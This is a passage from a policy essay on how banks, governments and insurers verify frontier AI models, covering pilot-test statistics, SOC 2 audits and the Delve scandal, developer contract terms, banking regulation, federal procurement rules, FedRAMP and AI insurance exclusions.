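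Buyers also have little commercial reason to check for some of the risks they cannot see. A bank loses money if a model gives customers the wrong balance, but if the same model helped somebody make a pathogen, most of the victims would have no connection to the bank.

### A typical purchase

A regional bank, for example, may want a model to answer customers' messages and refund disputed fees. Its procurement staff start with a questionnaire, in which they ask where the developer stores data, whether it trains on customers' messages and how soon it reports a breach. The bank gets its answers from the developer, and a large developer will probably send standard documents, such as the security reports in Anthropic's *Trust & Compliance Center*.

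Some buyers rely on paperwork alone. *AI Regulatory Compliance in 2026* (Rieben, 2026) describes a mid-sized organisation that had no machine learning in its own products but turned out to be using three AI systems, which screened job applicants, handled billing disputes and scored customers' credit. Its only documents about them were a vendor questionnaire and a contract. Rieben is a partner in a firm that sells audits, so he has a commercial interest in telling this story, but the story is plausible.

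A more careful bank reads the system card next. The card may show how the model did on hacking or biology tests, but it is unlikely to cover refunds of overdraft fees. The bank's security team then reads the developer's SOC 2 report.

The pilot test gives the bank its best evidence. Staff can run 1,000 past messages through the model and grade the replies. Suppose they find no serious mistake. If the true rate of serious mistakes is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably possible:

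p ≈ 3 / n

The limit for 1,000 cases is 0.3%, so a bank that handles two million messages a year could have a perfect pilot and still make up to 6,000 serious mistakes annually. To bring the limit down to one in 100,000, its staff would have to grade 300,000 faultless replies. At five minutes each, that is 25,000 hours, or about 14 people working for a year. Another AI model could do much of the grading, but somebody would then have to check that model's work. The formula also holds only if the test messages resemble the real ones, and fraudsters will send messages that nobody thought to include.

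After launch, the bank has to keep testing because the developer can change the service. Under the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI must notify a customer if an update materially reduces what the service can do. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to give thirty days' notice and leave. If the bank has kept its 1,000 test cases, it can rerun them in that time.

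The same agreement limits testing by forbidding customers from bypassing "any protective measures or safety mitigations", which testers do to find out whether safeguards hold. A customer that breaks this rule also loses the agreement's protection against claims for indirect losses. Anthropic's terms forbid reverse engineering. Neither ban stops a bank from testing ordinary replies, but a bank should get written permission before attacking its own chatbot the way a criminal would.

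Nobody appears to have measured how many buyers take all these steps. Indirect evidence, including the SOC 2 scandal described below, suggests that many accept documents without checking them.

### How SOC 2 became a condition of sale

No American statute requires cloud companies to have a SOC 2 report. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants introduced the report in the early 2010s. An accounting firm examines a company's security controls and, if the company wants, its controls over availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three months to a year.

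According to Rieben, buyers around 2010 vetted cloud vendors with spreadsheets and recorded whatever the vendors answered. Then some large customers began to insist on independent evidence, and within a few years a vendor without it could not close a deal with a big company. A vendor could pay for one examination and show the report to every customer, and customers got evidence they could not have afforded to collect themselves. Buyers could insist on this evidence because a company that disliked one payroll vendor, for example, could usually find another.

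ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard under which Schellman certified Anthropic, could spread in the same way. An accredited firm reviews the company's documents, tests its controls on matters such as human oversight and bias, and comes back every year. Large developers can easily afford this, so buyers could probably require the certificate before buying. But the requirement would change very little at a developer that already has one.

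A company seeking the certificate sets its own objectives, assesses its own risks, and chooses which of the standard's listed controls to apply, giving reasons for any it omits. The certifier checks whether the company runs the system it has described. The standard sets no minimum accuracy for a model and no limit on dangerous capabilities. Rieben argues that managing risk over a model's whole life is the only approach that copes with drift, meaning gradual change in how the model performs. But the certificate shows only that the vendor has a procedure for drift, so the bank would still have to rerun its own test cases to find out that the model had become too generous with refunds.

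A SOC 2 report comes closer to covering the security of a model's weights, because it deals with who can access a company's systems. But the company decides which systems the report includes, and an accountant who samples access records does not test whether a foreign intelligence service could steal a model.

### The Delve affair

Buyers also depend on the honesty of whoever prepares and signs the report. In March 2026 an anonymous group accused Delve, a start-up that automated compliance work, of faking evidence and writing auditors' conclusions for firms that approved them without checking (DeepDelver 2026, *Delve*). Cyber Matters' *The Delve Reckoning* reports that 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports were essentially the same document, including the grammatical errors, with the company name changed. All 259 Type II reports claimed that there had been no security incidents.

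DevelopmentCorporate's *The Delve Whistleblower Files* reports that Delve denied fabricating audit reports and that a Delve employee later passed internal screenshots and videos to DeepDelver. The start-up programme Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory around 3 April (Captain Compliance, *The Delve Scandal*, 2026).

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. SOC 2 reports need to disclose only significant incidents, and many small companies go a year without one, so Cyber Matters overstates the case when it treats the 259 clean records as close to impossible. Audit firms also reuse templates. But the auditors' conclusions were allegedly in place before clients had described their companies, which is hard to explain innocently.

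A buyer with one of these reports could not have seen the pattern, which became visible only when somebody compared hundreds of them. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, Delve told the magazine in January that it had over 1,000 customers, so many buyers presumably took its reports at face value. The affair matters for frontier models because many businesses get them through products built by start-ups. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on a flawed certificate may themselves be liable. A buyer can at least look up the audit firm, check which systems the report covers, and read the exceptions and the list of controls that the vendor expects its customers to operate.

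### Where the contract puts the loss

If the bank's checks miss something, the contract largely determines who pays. The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as of November 2026, with OpenAI's May 2025 agreement. OpenAI's newer version, dated 1 January 2026, keeps the twelve-month cap and the exclusion of indirect losses, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
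|---|---|---|
| Promise about quality | None; the service and its outputs come "as is" | The service will match its documentation in all material respects |
| Limit on damages | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | The same, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
| Lost profits and other indirect losses | Excluded | Excluded, unless the developer breaks its security or confidentiality promises or is grossly negligent |
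| Developer's indemnity | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| Who must check the outputs | The customer | The customer |

Suppose the bank pays the developer $300,000 a year, and the model sends 40,000 customers' account details to the wrong people. Notices, compensation and legal claims cost the bank $12 million. Under either contract, the bank could normally recover at most $300,000, or 2.5% of its loss. To recover anything, it would have to show that the developer broke the contract or was negligent. Anthropic's cap expressly applies to negligence. If OpenAI broke its security promises, the bank could also claim for indirect losses, but the cap would still apply.

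An indemnity is a promise to cover the other party if an outsider sues. Both developers limit theirs to intellectual property claims, so neither would help a hospital whose patient sues over a wrong dose. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, also withdraw cover for a model's output if the customer disabled or ignored safety features.

Customers give indemnities too. Under the May 2025 agreement, a business must cover OpenAI against outsiders' claims related to the applications the business builds, and the cap does not apply to this indemnity. If someone harmed by the bank's chatbot sued OpenAI, the bank might have to pay the whole award. Anthropic asks for less. Its customers must cover claims about the data they supply and about uses that break its rules. OpenAI's November terms also make customers responsible for supervising its agents and for what those agents do on their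 behalf.

Anthropic's terms let it suspend a service that the law forbids it to supply, and they exclude any liability for the consequences. That exclusion would bar a claim by a customer that lost nineteen days of work when Fable 5 became unavailable in June.

In March 2025, 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability, 33% offered an indemnity for intellectual property and 17% promised that the product would match its documentation, according to figures from the contract-data company TermScout and Stanford's CodeX centre, reproduced in State of AI. OpenAI makes the promise about documentation, which could be valuable if "documentation" included the system card. A buyer with any bargaining power should ask for a contract that defines it that way.

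Developers have a reasonable case for a cap. One fault in a model could hit every customer in the same week, and a developer that owed them all full damages might not survive. The developer also can't see how the bank has connected the model to its accounts. But the terms treat faults in the bank's set-up and faults in the model alike. When the fault is in the model, the bank bears most of the loss even though it had no means of inspecting the model, so the developer has less reason to look for such faults.

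### Banks and their regulators

Bank regulators hold the buyer answerable. Under joint guidance that the federal banking agencies issued in 2023, a bank that uses an outside supplier remains fully responsible for operating safely and legally.

On 17 April 2026 the agencies also replaced their 15-year-old guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from decisions based on a model's output. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It treats validation of a supplier's model as an important part of managing that risk, even if the supplier withholds the code, data and method. Validators examine the model's design, compare its outputs with actual outcomes, and keep monitoring it in use. For example, they can compare a model's predictions of loan defaults with the defaults that later occur.

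However, a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a bank's loan formula but not the frontier model that talks to its customers and refunds their money. Regulators cannot enforce the guidance even for the models it covers, though they can act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reads the exclusion narrowly, because banks' general duties to manage risk still cover generative and agentic AI.

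The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners. The framework (OCC, 2026) lists sixteen subjects, including testing and supplier risk, and notes that a simple agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal text. By that reasoning, the refund chatbot deserves close attention. But the OCC does not expect banks to measure themselves against the framework, according to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (Newsroom America, 2026). *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, received a similar set of questions and risk tiers for their examiners in September.

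The Consumer Bankers Association's *Third Party Risk Management* (2026) reports that banks often lack the bargaining power to obtain information, audit rights or contractual protection from dominant suppliers, particularly in cloud computing and AI. The association wrote it with three other trade groups after a meeting that included JPMorgan Chase and Anthropic. Detailed guidance helps because a bank can tell a supplier that the bank's regulator expects an answer. One participant said that changes such as the exclusion of generative AI could weaken banks' oversight of suppliers.

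The trade groups also want regulators to stop criticising banks for failing to get information "that is not commercially available". This is fair to a small bank that asked for the information and didn't get it. But if regulators agreed unconditionally, a developer could reduce every bank's duty by refusing to sell the information. If regulators required certain answers before any bank could use a model for important work, the developer would have to provide them or lose all banks as customers for that work.

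American policy seems to be moving away from that kind of pressure. In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap new limits on when examiners may criticise banks, warning that the limits could obstruct oversight of AI risks (Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). The rules on suppliers may also change. In September the agencies asked for comments on a new version (Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026)).

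### A thousand buyers and one audit

Even buyers that could test a model properly may find that testing costs more than it saves them. Suppose 1,000 businesses use the same model, and each would save $20,000 if it knew the model's faults. A test that finds them costs $50,000. Any business that ran the test alone would lose $30,000, so none would. One shared audit for $5 million would give all of them the same knowledge and save them $20 million in total. That is a net gain of $15 million, or $15,000 each if they split the bill equally.

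The audit may still not happen. Once the findings spread, a business saves its $20,000 whether or not it paid its $5,000 share, so each would prefer to let the others pay. Economists call this free-riding. A smaller group could buy the audit, but it would need at least 250 members, because no business will pay more than the $20,000 it saves. If 500 joined, each would gain $10,000 after paying its $10,000 share, while the 500 that stayed out would gain $20,000 each. The audit would be easier to fund if the savings were uneven. A single bank that stood to save $6 million would buy it by itself, and the other 999 businesses would benefit without paying.

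All this assumes the developer will open its records to the auditor. Neither developer's main terms give customers a right to inspect those records, so an organiser needs leverage over the developer as well as money.

The developer could organise the audit most easily. It already bills all 1,000 businesses and could add $5,000 to each bill, which is roughly how vendors recover the cost of SOC 2 reports. But it would then choose its own auditor, and it may not want its customers to know what the auditor finds. The cloud companies that resell frontier models also have many customers, and they have more bargaining power than any single customer. But their independence is doubtful because Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns one in OpenAI.

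A buyers' association would have fewer conflicts. It could pay for the audit from members' fees and share the findings only with members, which would give outsiders a reason to join. The American bank trade groups already want regulators to support shared standards and certification, so that banks don't each have to investigate the same supplier. European financial firms have gone further with cloud computing, jointly auditing large providers, including Google Cloud in 2020, through the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group. European law helps them by requiring banks' contracts for critical technology services to include rights of access and audit. An American group would have to negotiate for those rights, and its members could violate competition law if they threatened to boycott a developer together.

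Governments, which buy on a large scale, and insurers, which cover many deployers at once, could also organise an audit. For banks, the regulators might do the audit themselves. The Bank Service Company Act allows federal agencies to examine companies that perform certain services for banks, and the trade groups discuss using it to hold suppliers accountable in the longer term. Whether supplying a general-purpose model counts as such a service is debatable. The agencies also keep their examination reports confidential, so if 100 of the 1,000 buyers were banks, at most those 100 would see the findings.

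## What can governments demand as buyers?

A government that won't license frontier models still buys them, and can refuse any that do not meet its terms. It is in a much stronger position than a regional bank because it can write the contract itself.

A federal agency needs a statute to bind a whole industry, but it has much more freedom as a buyer. In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), the Supreme Court held that the government, like a private customer, may choose whom it deals with and on what terms. In May 2026, when the White House was considering vetting models before release, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kicking the Tires* (2026) pointed out that it was unclear what authority would let a president require this. Agencies don't face that uncertainty when they set contract terms for the products they buy.

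But contract terms bind only companies that choose to sell to the government, and the usual penalty for breaking them is losing the contract. A developer that dislikes the terms can keep selling to everyone else.

Courts also limit how far a buyer's conditions can extend beyond the purchase. In 2021 President Biden required many federal contractors to have their staff vaccinated against covid-19, arguing that this would make contracting more efficient. Three federal appeals courts ruled against the policy, largely because they thought procurement law did not give the president such general power over contractors' workforces. An agency that insists on testing a model before using it is probably well within the limits, but requiring the developer to change what it sells to the public would look more like the vaccination rule.

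### What federal contracts now require

Two of the main documents come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), known as M-25-22, covers AI contracts that agencies put out for bids from the end of September 2025. No later memorandum appears to have replaced it.

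Under M-25-22, agencies must test a product before choosing it, as far as practicable. The contract must let them keep evaluating its performance and risks, for example every quarter, and the vendor must give them the access and time to do so. The test data should resemble the agency's real data and stay hidden from the vendor, so the vendor cannot tune the model to the test. An agency may let the vendor run the tests instead, but should then get results detailed enough to reproduce. The memorandum does not cover intelligence agencies, national security systems or ordinary commercial software that includes some AI.

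These are better rights than most businesses get, but agencies use them to check whether a product suits their work, not whether the model would help someone make a pathogen.

Under the second memorandum, M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), every new contract for a language model must require the model to be truthful and ideologically neutral. The memorandum carries out an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Digital Policy Alert lists the memorandum as in force since March 2026 and due to lapse in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. National security systems are exempt, though OMB encourages their managers to follow it. According to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026), the Pentagon issued guidance in October on applying the same principles to its purchases.

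Agencies must ask the vendor for its acceptable use policy, user guides, a way to report bad outputs, and a model, system or data card. If they need more, they can request the results of bias tests or details of any changes the developer made to satisfy a foreign government. Hickok (2026) objects that the memorandum lets vendors evaluate themselves and applies little scrutiny to existing contracts.

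System cards often describe dangerous capabilities as well as bias. A footnote in M-26-04 allows agencies to use these documents more broadly when they compare bids, if they announced the criteria in advance. An agency could therefore favour the developer with better safety evidence without any new rule.

The third document is a standard contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many other agencies use. GSA issued the final text in late September 2026 and made it mandatory for new contracts from 19 October, ahead of formal rulemaking. Most of the clause protects government data, but it also has safety terms. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government may run automated assessments of a model for safety, bias and truthfulness, and may suspend its use at any time. The contractor has seven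 days to report a change that materially weakens the model's safeguards, increases its bias or makes it less accurate.

| | M-25-22 | M-26-04 | GSA clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and performance | Agencies test before buying and during the contract | No safety test, but system cards may describe risks | Right to assess and suspend; seven days' notice of weaker safeguards |
| Neutrality | No specific rule | Truthfulness and ideological neutrality | "Reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity; right to check for "unsolicited ideological content" |
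| Data rights | No training of commercial models on non-public agency data without consent | Little | Detailed limits on how contractors handle government data |
| Permitted use | Licence should fit the intended use | Vendor supplies its acceptable use policy | Clause overrides conflicting vendor terms |

None of the three sets a limit on dangerous capabilities. The government has wanted developers to impose fewer restrictions on how their models are used, even where the developers regard some of those restrictions as safety measures. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. GSA released its first draft of the clause soon after what Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases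 Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) calls a "very public breakup". The final clause takes precedence over any conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

Canada's federal government bases its conditions on the decision a system will help make. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, issued in 2019, a department must assess a system's likely effect on people before using it and publish the result. If the system rates above the lowest of four impact levels, the department must also have a qualified expert review it. If the software is proprietary, the department must keep the right to test it and to let outsiders audit it when necessary. M-25-22 gives American agencies a similar right to test, but does not require them to secure access for an outside auditor. Both rules cover only what the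 government itself does with a system, so the Canadian one is no better on dangerous capabilities.

### FedRAMP as a working model

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), run by the General Services Administration, shows how a condition of sale can lead to one check that many buyers share. It began in 2011 as a way to approve cloud services for federal use, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022.

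In the traditional process, a cloud provider first documents how it meets security controls from a NIST catalogue. A service that handles moderately sensitive data needs more than 300 of them. The provider then hires an accredited private assessor, which tests the controls and writes a report. An official at a federal agency reads the whole package and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. If the agency authorises the service, the provider must keep reporting weaknesses and pay for a new assessment every year.

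Other agencies can then reuse the package. The 2022 law requires them to presume that the assessment is adequate, although each agency still decides for itself whether to authorise the service. The thousand businesses that could not organise a shared audit of a frontier model lacked a customer that could make the audit a condition of sale.

FedRAMP assessors have the same conflict of interest that Gujarat's auditors had, because the providers they assess choose and pay them. But government staff see the full evidence, and the assessor does not make the final decision. In Illinois, by contrast, the state may never see an unredacted audit report.

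Companies have complained about FedRAMP for years. Approval has often taken more than a year, and a provider traditionally had to find an agency willing to sponsor it before it could start, which is difficult for a company with no federal customers. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office found that cost estimates varied widely, with some in the millions of dollars. Changes to an approved service can also need review, so government customers may get new features later than everyone else. In 2019 the GAO reported that 15 of the 24 largest agencies did not always use the scheme. FedRAMP 20x, a reform GSA announced in March 2025, replaces much of the paperwork with automated checks, and its first pilot did not require a sponsor.

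Delay would be a bigger problem for frontier models because developers replace them so quickly. FedRAMP also depends on controls that NIST has already written. It can establish who has access to the servers a model runs on, but there is no equivalent catalogue of controls for what the model itself may be able to do.

### Contracts that depend on a safety review

On 11 May 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, asked President Trump to use federal contracts to enforce a safety review. ARI's letter (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) proposed that NIST and its testing centre develop evaluation methods. Developers would then have to complete the evaluation and receive "a greenlight for release" to get federal contracts. According to Reuters' *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* (2026), those that failed would lose the work.

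The review would cover developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing for frontier training in the past year or had at least $500 million in annual AI revenue. ARI preferred these thresholds to one based on a model's characteristics, which it expected to become outdated as developers improved the software around their models. It wanted the review to cover hacking and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and suggested also considering deception and self-replication.

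The proposal would attach a consequence to test results, but Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed three weeks later, includes no such condition. The letter does not say what score a model would need for a greenlight. Without a published standard, a developer could not tell in advance whether it would pass, and a refusal would be hard to challenge. ARI makes a similar complaint about current policy in its later blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, where it accuses the administration of "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria".

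Making a greenlight for *release* a condition of government contracts also goes further than testing what the government buys. A company could challenge the condition in court as an attempt to regulate its private sales, and the vaccination cases suggest that the company might win. The condition would be easier to defend if it applied only to the models that agencies use, but it would then protect fewer people.

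ARI itself warned that the next administration could easily reverse an executive order, and it urged Trump to work with Congress on a statute. Its blueprint relies on binding federal standards and government examiners. If there were enough private verifiers, each developer would eventually choose one for each type of risk and the government would assign a second. Developers would keep some choice, but it would be harder for them to benefit from picking a lenient verifier.

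### Assessors the developer does not pay

In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposed a different kind of assessor, federally funded research and development centres. These are private or university-run organisations that work mainly for government sponsors. The proposal names four, including the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The centres' agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for money. They already have secure facilities and technical staff.

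The proposal is meant to strengthen the June order, not federal purchasing. The NSA director helps set that order's classified test and also applies it, so nobody outside would catch a mistake. The research centres would assess the models, and government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP.

Combined with ARI's idea, this would remove FedRAMP's main weakness, because the developer would no longer pay its assessor. But the assessor would not be independent of the government. The Pentagon sponsors some of these centres and also buys AI models, so a centre might hesitate to report that a model its sponsor wanted was unsafe. The centres would also need people who understand frontier training, and METR and the developers are already competing to hire them.

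### How much leverage does a federal contract give?

Federal sales were a small part of the leading developers' business when they first signed large government deals. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A month later OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products to federal agencies for $1. Even if the Pentagon spent the full $200 million in one year, that would be only 4% of revenue for a developer with $5 billion in annual revenue.

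A government's leverage as a buyer shrinks as the developer grows. Suppose a developer makes $100 million a year in profit from federal sales, and waiting for a greenlight delays a release by two weeks and permanently loses it a third of its revenue for those weeks. If its annual revenue is $5 billion, the delay costs about $64 million, so it would probably accept the review. If its annual revenue is $50 billion, the delay costs about $640 million, and it would do better to give up its federal customers.

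A developer can also avoid the choice by selling the government a separate version. In 2025, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Gov and Anthropic introduced Claude Gov. If a contract requires stronger safeguards, the developer can add them only to the government version. Tests of dangerous capabilities would be more useful to the public than those safeguards, because the two versions may share most of their training, but only if the agency published the results.

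These figures probably understate the government's influence. A company that sells its product for $1 evidently wants something else, such as later contracts or a reputation for reliability. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that large technology companies were pitching ideas in August 2026 to keep receiving federal contracts. Contractors that build a model into products for the government could also press its developer to pass the review. But none of this affects a foreign developer that has no federal business to lose.

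### Political conditions and fewer suppliers

A government that can withhold contracts over safety can also do so over politics. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that officials who vet models might first ask for guardrails against cyberweapons and later ask why a model disagrees with federal policy. M-26-04 already makes a model's treatment of political subjects a condition of sale, and the President's response to Anthropic shows that a company can lose customers across the government after a dispute with one department.

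In response to some of this criticism, GSA removed most references to "unbiased AI principles" from its clause and dropped a ban on embedding partisan judgements. But in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology said the wording still left "a little bit of room" for an official to pressure a vendor. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said she did not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant.

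ARI proposed that reviewers step aside while their part of the government is in a lawsuit or contract dispute with the developer. This rule would have been relevant that spring, when Anthropic was suing the Pentagon, which includes the NSA. It would not stop pressure from the White House, though. The federal testing centre's staff now report informally to an office there, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Published criteria would help more, because a company that met them and still lost its contract would have evidence of unfair treatment.

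Strict terms can also leave agencies with fewer products to choose from. Critics objected to the broad scope of GSA's first draft and its ban on foreign AI, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia then objected that the June version might exclude open-source AI, as reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, welcomed some of the changes but called the obligations for developers of open-weight models unworkable (PSC, 2026). Large suppliers can spread the cost of compliance over many contracts, but a start-up that must spend $2 million to qualify and expects $250,000 a year in federal profit would need eight years to recover its money.

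The final clause relaxes the rules on foreign control for fully open models, whose developers publish the code and training data as well as the weights. Models whose developers publish only the weights do not get the same exception, even though an agency can run them on its own computers, test them for as long as it likes and keep the same version until it chooses to change. The rules on foreign control may therefore discourage agencies from buying some of the models they could check most thoroughly.

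## Do insurers check AI risk, or refuse to cover it?

An insurer has a better reason to check than an auditor on a fixed fee, because the insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk. The AI Frontiers essay favored insurers over licensed verifiers for this reason. So far, though, large American insurers have mostly obtained the right to exclude AI from their ordinary policies. A few specialist insurers test the products that deployers build, but hardly any insurer seems to examine the frontier models those products use.

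### How an insurer can make its customers more careful

Insurance on its own can make people less careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. A bank with cover for its chatbot's mistakes has less reason to spend money preventing them. Insurers can counter this by asking, before they offer cover, who reviews the chatbot's refunds. They can also make the policy conditional on an employee approving every refund above $500, send an inspector to check, and charge careful customers less. After a loss, they can refuse to pay a customer that broke a condition or lied on its application.

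Suppose the employee's reviews would cost the bank $30,000 a year and cut its expected losses by $50,000. Without insurance, the bank would pay for them. If it were fully insured at a flat premium, it would not, because the insurer would get all the savings. If the insurer takes $40,000 off the premium in return for the reviews, the bank and the insurer each gain $10,000. But the insurer has to know the reviews take place, and if an inspection costs more than the combined gain of $20,000, neither will want to pay for one.

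Fire insurers have helped shape safety rules that governments enforce. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) notes that private bodies, chiefly the National Fire Protection Association, write America's fire codes. Fire insurers founded the association in 1896. The codes have no legal force until a state or city adopts them. Almost all do, partly because insurers grade how strictly each community enforces its code and set premiums accordingly.

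Car insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959 and still fund it. It crash-tests cars separately from the federal government and publishes the ratings. In 2012 it added a test in which only the front corner of the car hits a barrier. Three of the first 11 models earned one of the top two grades, and manufacturers redesigned their cars although no law required it. The institute reports that drivers of cars rated "good" in its older frontal test are 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated "poor". Some of that gap may come from other differences between the cars.

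In both cases the insurers shared the cost, so no company had to pay alone for research its rivals could copy. They could also learn from thousands of fires and crashes every year. AI insurers have no comparable institute and far fewer claims.

### The wording of the exclusions

Most business insurance policies do not mention AI, so insurers pay for some losses that AI causes because no clause excludes them. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). The law firm Jones Day (2026) gives the example of a logistics platform that fails and disrupts a supply chain, a loss that a cyber or property policy might cover.

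The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard exclusions, as well as the forms most American insurers build on. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to attach three optional exclusions to commercial general liability policies, which pay when a business injures someone, damages property or commits a wrong such as defamation. The broadest form, CG 40 47, removes all three kinds of cover for harm "arising out of" generative AI. CG 40 48 removes only cover for wrongs such as defamation, and CG 35 08 removes injury and damage from cover for products and completed work. All three forms define generative AI as any machine-based learning system "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses", according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* from the Big "I", a trade association of insurance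 agents.

Many American courts take "arising out of" to require only a loose causal link, although they also tend to resolve doubts about an exclusion in the customer's favour. According to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026), the exclusion could apply to a contractor who used AI only for a single estimate, if that estimate contributes to a later claim. The form makes no exception for a contractor who had an engineer check the estimate.

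The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote an even broader exclusion for policies that cover directors' decisions and professional mistakes, removing cover for "any actual or alleged use" of AI by anyone. Under a literal reading, a company could lose its cover because a claimant's lawyer mentioned AI in the complaint, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm. Carrier Management (2026) reported that, as of July, no leading court case had settled how broadly such clauses apply.

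### How common are they?

Rosanes reports that the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage counted 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to the end of July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, a later article (Rosanes, 2026), cites the same 2,369 records, but they do not support its headline. Each record is a filing with a state, so an insurer that files one form in 49 states can create 49 records without adding the exclusion to any policy. AIG, for example, has said that it has no current plans to use the exclusion it filed, according to CSIS. An exclusion filed only once could also be added to thousands of policies.

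Published approval rates differ widely. The Information reported in April that state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests, and CSIS and PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* both repeat that figure. Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* (2026) cites the data company Insuraviews, which found that by late April regulators had approved just over 41% and rejected fewer than 1%. If the remaining filings were still pending, regulators had approved about 98% of those they had decided. On either count, regulators rarely refuse, and when they do, the usual reasons include overly broad wording and missing definitions.

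Verisk's Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, told Carrier Management that without exclusions, underwriters might refuse to insure a customer at all. But competition discourages broad exclusions, because they make a policy harder to sell. Some British insurers are replacing implied AI cover with explicit cover, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

CSIS argues that insurance has become the most important de facto regulator of AI deployment in America and is "regulating by withdrawal". Fathom, which promotes independent verification organisations, paid for the study, and one of the study's four recommendations is to license such organisations. The claim looks too strong, because businesses adopted AI without waiting to find out whether they were insured, and many think they are. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) surveyed 600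 people who help buy corporate insurance in six countries. More than 60% of those at medium-sized and large firms believed their policies already covered generative AI.

An exclusion is also a poor way to regulate. A hospital that tests its model every week and one that never tests lose the same cover, so neither learns anything from the exclusion or is rewarded for being careful. An exclusion does end moral hazard, since a company that bears its own losses has a strong reason to prevent them. But a small company may be judgment-proof, meaning it could not pay the damages it owes, and without insurance its victims may get nothing.

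### Why AI is hard to insure

Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out in 1982. Jia and colleagues applied these criteria to generative AI for the Geneva Association, a research body whose members are the chief executives of insurance companies.

| Criterion | What an insurer needs | Difficulty with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
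| Randomness | Losses that occur by chance | Without good validation, nobody can tell whether failures are random |
| Maximum possible loss | A worst case it can afford | Fails: bad code or a long-running fault could cause massive disruption |
| Average loss | A typical claim of manageable size | Fails: incidents may be costly, and past data are scarce |
| Loss frequency | Enough claims to estimate a rate | Little data yet, though enough claims are likely in the medium term |
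| Information asymmetry | To know roughly what the customer knows | Fails: insurers struggle to verify the risk or how customers manage it |
| Premiums | A price that covers the risk and that customers can pay | Uncertainty raises prices, which small firms may not afford |
| Coverage limits | Limits high enough to be useful | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | Some uses create harmful or biased content |
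| Legal permissibility | Settled law | Copyright, liability and AI rules keep changing |

The Geneva Association (2026) highlights the three failures in its summary. CSIS's list of key judgments wrongly includes loss frequency among them, though its main text gives the right three. According to CSIS, five of the other criteria are under strain and one is satisfied. Jia and colleagues themselves call the ratings inherently subjective.

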